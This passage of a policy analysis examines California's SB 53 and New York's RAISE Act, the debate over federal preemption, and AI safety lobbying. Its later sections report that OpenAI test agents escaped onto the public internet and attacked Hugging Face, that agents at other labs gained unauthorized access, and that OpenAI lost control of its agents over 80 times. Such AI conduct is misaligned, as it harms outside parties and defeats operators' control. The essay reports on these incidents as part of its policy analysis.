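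In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) drew a stricter test than Thierer's from how Congress had treated earlier technologies. They concluded that overriding a single state makes sense when its rule is an outlier, has serious flaws and is likely to become the national standard. Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food met all three conditions. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought in September 2025 that no state AI law yet met the test and that the frontier bills were mostly about transparency.

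Fu and Phillips-Robins also found that Congress usually supplies a federal rule when it preempts state law. As they read Supreme Court precedent, it generally has to, because Congress can't bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private companies in it. That is a stronger argument for Carson's position than the Section 230 analogy, and he didn't use it in his testimony. But their analysis also helps Thierer, because they thought the case for federal regulation was strongest in model development, which is what SB 53 and RAISE cover.

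### Fifty sets of rules

The cost of a patchwork is a separate complaint, because it arises only if state laws differ. After Newsom signed SB 53, the American Innovators Network warned of "50-state compliance regimes" that would hurt start-ups. Longe and Barkley (2025), of the James Madison Institute in Florida, accused the 260 legislators of protecting their turf and pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills introduced that year. By June 2026 the complaint had reached campaign advertising. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that an early ad against Alex Bores, the RAISE sponsor who was running for Congress, said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork".

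Counting bills overstates the problem, because most bills fail. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024, most of them narrow. Many dealt with sexual imagery or political advertising, and only Colorado's imposed broad duties on developers. By October 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had frontier laws. All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

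New York's decision to follow California is the best reply to the objection that state laws create a patchwork. In September 2025 Hochul complained that different rules in each state were no model for inspiring innovation, a remark Thierer quoted approvingly. Three months later she signed RAISE and said it created "a unified benchmark" with California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, agreed that the alignment was a step toward reducing the patchwork.

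But aligning the two laws weakened the argument for states as laboratories, because Congress can learn less from two states with nearly the same law than from two with different ones. Industry lobbyists had pressed for the alignment, and New York gave up its ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risks, the part of RAISE that ARI had most wanted. The remaining experiment is smaller and mainly tests whether New York's 72-hour deadline and dedicated office produce better information than California gets.

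### National security

Thierer wanted Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models in particular, partly because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He wanted NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee these models, and he was open to light federal rules on transparency or liability. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who testified at the same hearing, argued on constitutional grounds that matters affecting the country's economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone (*Kevin Frazier Testimony*).

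The intelligence argument is a good reason not to let a state decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but SB 53 and RAISE leave that assessment to the developer. Still, an incident involving such a weapon would be a national emergency, and a state emergency office or financial regulator is an odd place to send the first report. Carson, who spent years at the Pentagon, could accept most of this, since he also wants federal agencies to set the standards eventually. He and Thierer disagree about whether developers should answer to the states until then.

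In the meantime, ARI has announced a program to promote AI policy in all 50 states, with a dozen new staff, and Carson said that "the state arena can no longer be treated as a secondary front", according to Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*. If the program succeeds, it will increase the pressure on Congress to write a national framework. It could also produce more of the differing state laws that critics complain about, unless other states copy California as closely as New York did.

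## How have the two laws fared?

California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, so all the evidence of how these laws work in practice comes from California. Both bills lost strong provisions before they became law, and one of California's cuts mattered within a year.

### What the bills lost on the way

California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, seven months after Wiener introduced it, and Newsom signed it on September 29. Lawmakers had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. One change limited the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm.

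New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, but the bill waited six months for a decision. In early December Hochul crossed out the whole text and replaced it with something close to a copy of SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported. AI companies and start-ups had been urging her to follow California. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, she treated this as her best offer, the sponsors couldn't accept it, and for a while the talks seemed stuck. The two sides then agreed on a version that kept California's language as its base:

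| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Test for the heaviest duties | Cost of computing | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The revenue test got less attention than the release ban, but it may let important companies escape the heaviest duties. City & State New York pointed out that an AI developer can raise billions from investors while bringing in little revenue, and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenue. The largest fine for a repeat violation also fell, from 6% of a year's revenue to 0.6% for a company with $500 million in revenue.

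Gounardes and Bores kept the 72-hour deadline, the new oversight office and the duty to report an incident that a company reasonably believes has happened. They also won some changes of wording, such as requiring a safety plan to explain how a developer will "handle" risks, rather than only how it will "approach" them, as in Hochul's draft. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors also claimed wider access to incident reports as a gain over California. Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step", which is fair, though New York's law goes only slightly further.

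Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the replacement, a chapter amendment, on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

### SB 53's first year

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation, and California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet.

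Much less is known about incident reports. CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect that the public would not be able to get them through records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized summaries, but only from 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, developers have filed.

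They do know of one serious incident that the law missed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Yet the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

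This is less surprising given how the law defines a critical safety incident. Nobody was physically hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could have applied. That category requires a higher catastrophic risk, and California evidently didn't read this to include hundreds of agents hacking another company unnoticed, though one could argue that it does. If New York reads its own law the same way, RAISE wouldn't cover a similar hack either, because the amended version copies California's definition. The June 2025 version might have covered one, since Axios listed a requirement to report security incidents among the provisions lost in Hochul's rewrite.

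Since the hack, the public has learned that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. Wiener said Newsom should have gone with the original draft, meaning SB 1047. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

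OpenAI agreed that SB 53 needed updating and in August asked for it to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law before it passed, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI is under investigation and has obvious reasons to sound cooperative, but its request makes it harder for the industry to argue that SB 53 already requires too much.

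### California sues OpenAI without SB 53

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the same two grounds. SB 53 could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general, and a breach of SB 53 might count as one.

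Some of Bonta's allegations would fit SB 53 well, namely that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. But whether SB 53 applies would depend on what OpenAI said and whether the policies were in its published framework. The older laws have the practical advantage of letting the state ask a court to make OpenAI stop the dangerous testing, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

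The complaint also suggests that the state isn't getting the information it needs. California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He had to open an investigation and issue subpoenas, and he says the company answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry. OpenAI's confidential risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services may have mentioned some of these episodes, but if they did, the information doesn't seem to have been enough for the attorney general.

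These are allegations, and an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta give that objection some support, although other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's. Florida has also used general law against OpenAI. Barmann notes that the state's attorney general sued the company in June, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

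Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, published a guide to implementing SB 53 six days before California sued. They call the law "a critical first step" but want the state to get better at evaluating AI systems and to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic matters as unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be. Their group includes Cuéllar, one of the leaders of the working group that inspired SB 53, so these concerns about reporting come from people who support the law.

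### The threat from Washington

A week before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Carson criticized the order for offering no federal replacement. Because an executive order can't repeal a state statute, this one relies on pressure. It threatened states with the loss of broadband money that Congress had already approved, as Government Technology reported, and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Hochul signed RAISE anyway, and SB 53 was still in force almost a year later.

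Congress is the greater threat because it can override state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Laws on the use of AI would have stayed in force. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

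Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the bill takes the current floor on state legislation and "turns it into a federal ceiling", which would stop state lawmakers from dealing with new harms. ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

This bill was harder for Carson to oppose than the 2025 moratorium, because Obernolte and Trahan were offering federal rules in exchange for preemption. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office also promised standards for auditing and whistleblower protection. In March Carson had told the Senate that preemption would require a genuine federal framework in return, and three months later he rejected a bill that contained at least part of one.

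His position is still consistent if "genuine" is read strictly. He had suggested that a framework could include liability standards and compulsory insurance, and a bill built largely around safety frameworks fell well short of that. But his statement made the preemption sound broader than it was in the text, which would still have let states regulate how people use AI. Safety groups answered that the provision would reach further in practice. That is plausible, because a rule about what a deployed model may do can force its developer to train it differently.

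In September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, which would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could appeal to a federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws. For ARI, this would be a much more tempting trade than the House draft, because a power to stop unsafe releases is close to what Hochul had cut from RAISE. But the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

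By December the pressure for preemption had eased, at least in the leading bills. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's June draft, by contrast, would have suspended such laws for three years. ARI's advertisements may have helped change the politics, but the summer's hacks probably did more. None of the three proposals had become law by December 4.

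### Illinois follows

Other states took up the two laws' approach while Congress argued. Illinois has enacted a frontier law, which Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and sees "signs of an emerging consensus."

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that usually prefers light regulation, considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Its support suggests SB 53's approach has become fairly mainstream. The approach has spread partly because it requires so little. Illinois is good evidence that states will copy a disclosure law, but it doesn't show whether they would copy a ban on unsafe releases, which New York considered and dropped.

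### Carson's super PACs and the Anthropic money

In 2025 Carson also founded Public First, a network of super PACs, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. They set up Public First to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC aligned with the AI industry that opposes much AI regulation.

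Leading the Future made an example of Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, while he negotiated over RAISE. The week Hochul sent back her rewrite, the group began advertising that RAISE would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs", according to Axios. Bores had to defend the bill to voters just as he was asking Hochul to sign it, and legislators in other states could see that they might face similar attacks if they sponsored a similar bill. That gave Carson a reason to build a counterweight, since legislators who feared such attacks might not use their states' freedom to legislate.

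In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group aligned with the network. That is more than six times the $3 million grant that ARI received from Open Philanthropy. The gift invites the charge that Carson's side serves the interests of one company. Anthropic had backed SB 53, and a law requiring safety frameworks is less of a threat to a lab that already publishes them than to a rival that doesn't. The gift is also awkward because Carson said at ARI's launch that technology companies had too many conflicts of interest to speak for the public. ARI still takes no corporate money, but that rule is less reassuring when its president co-founded a network whose allies do.

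Still, the policy record doesn't look like a favor to Anthropic. Three months before the gift, ARI publicly criticized SB 53, which Anthropic had backed. A month after the gift, Carson suggested compulsory insurance to the Senate, which would cost Anthropic and everyone else money. A better test will come if Anthropic supports a federal bill that ARI considers too weak.
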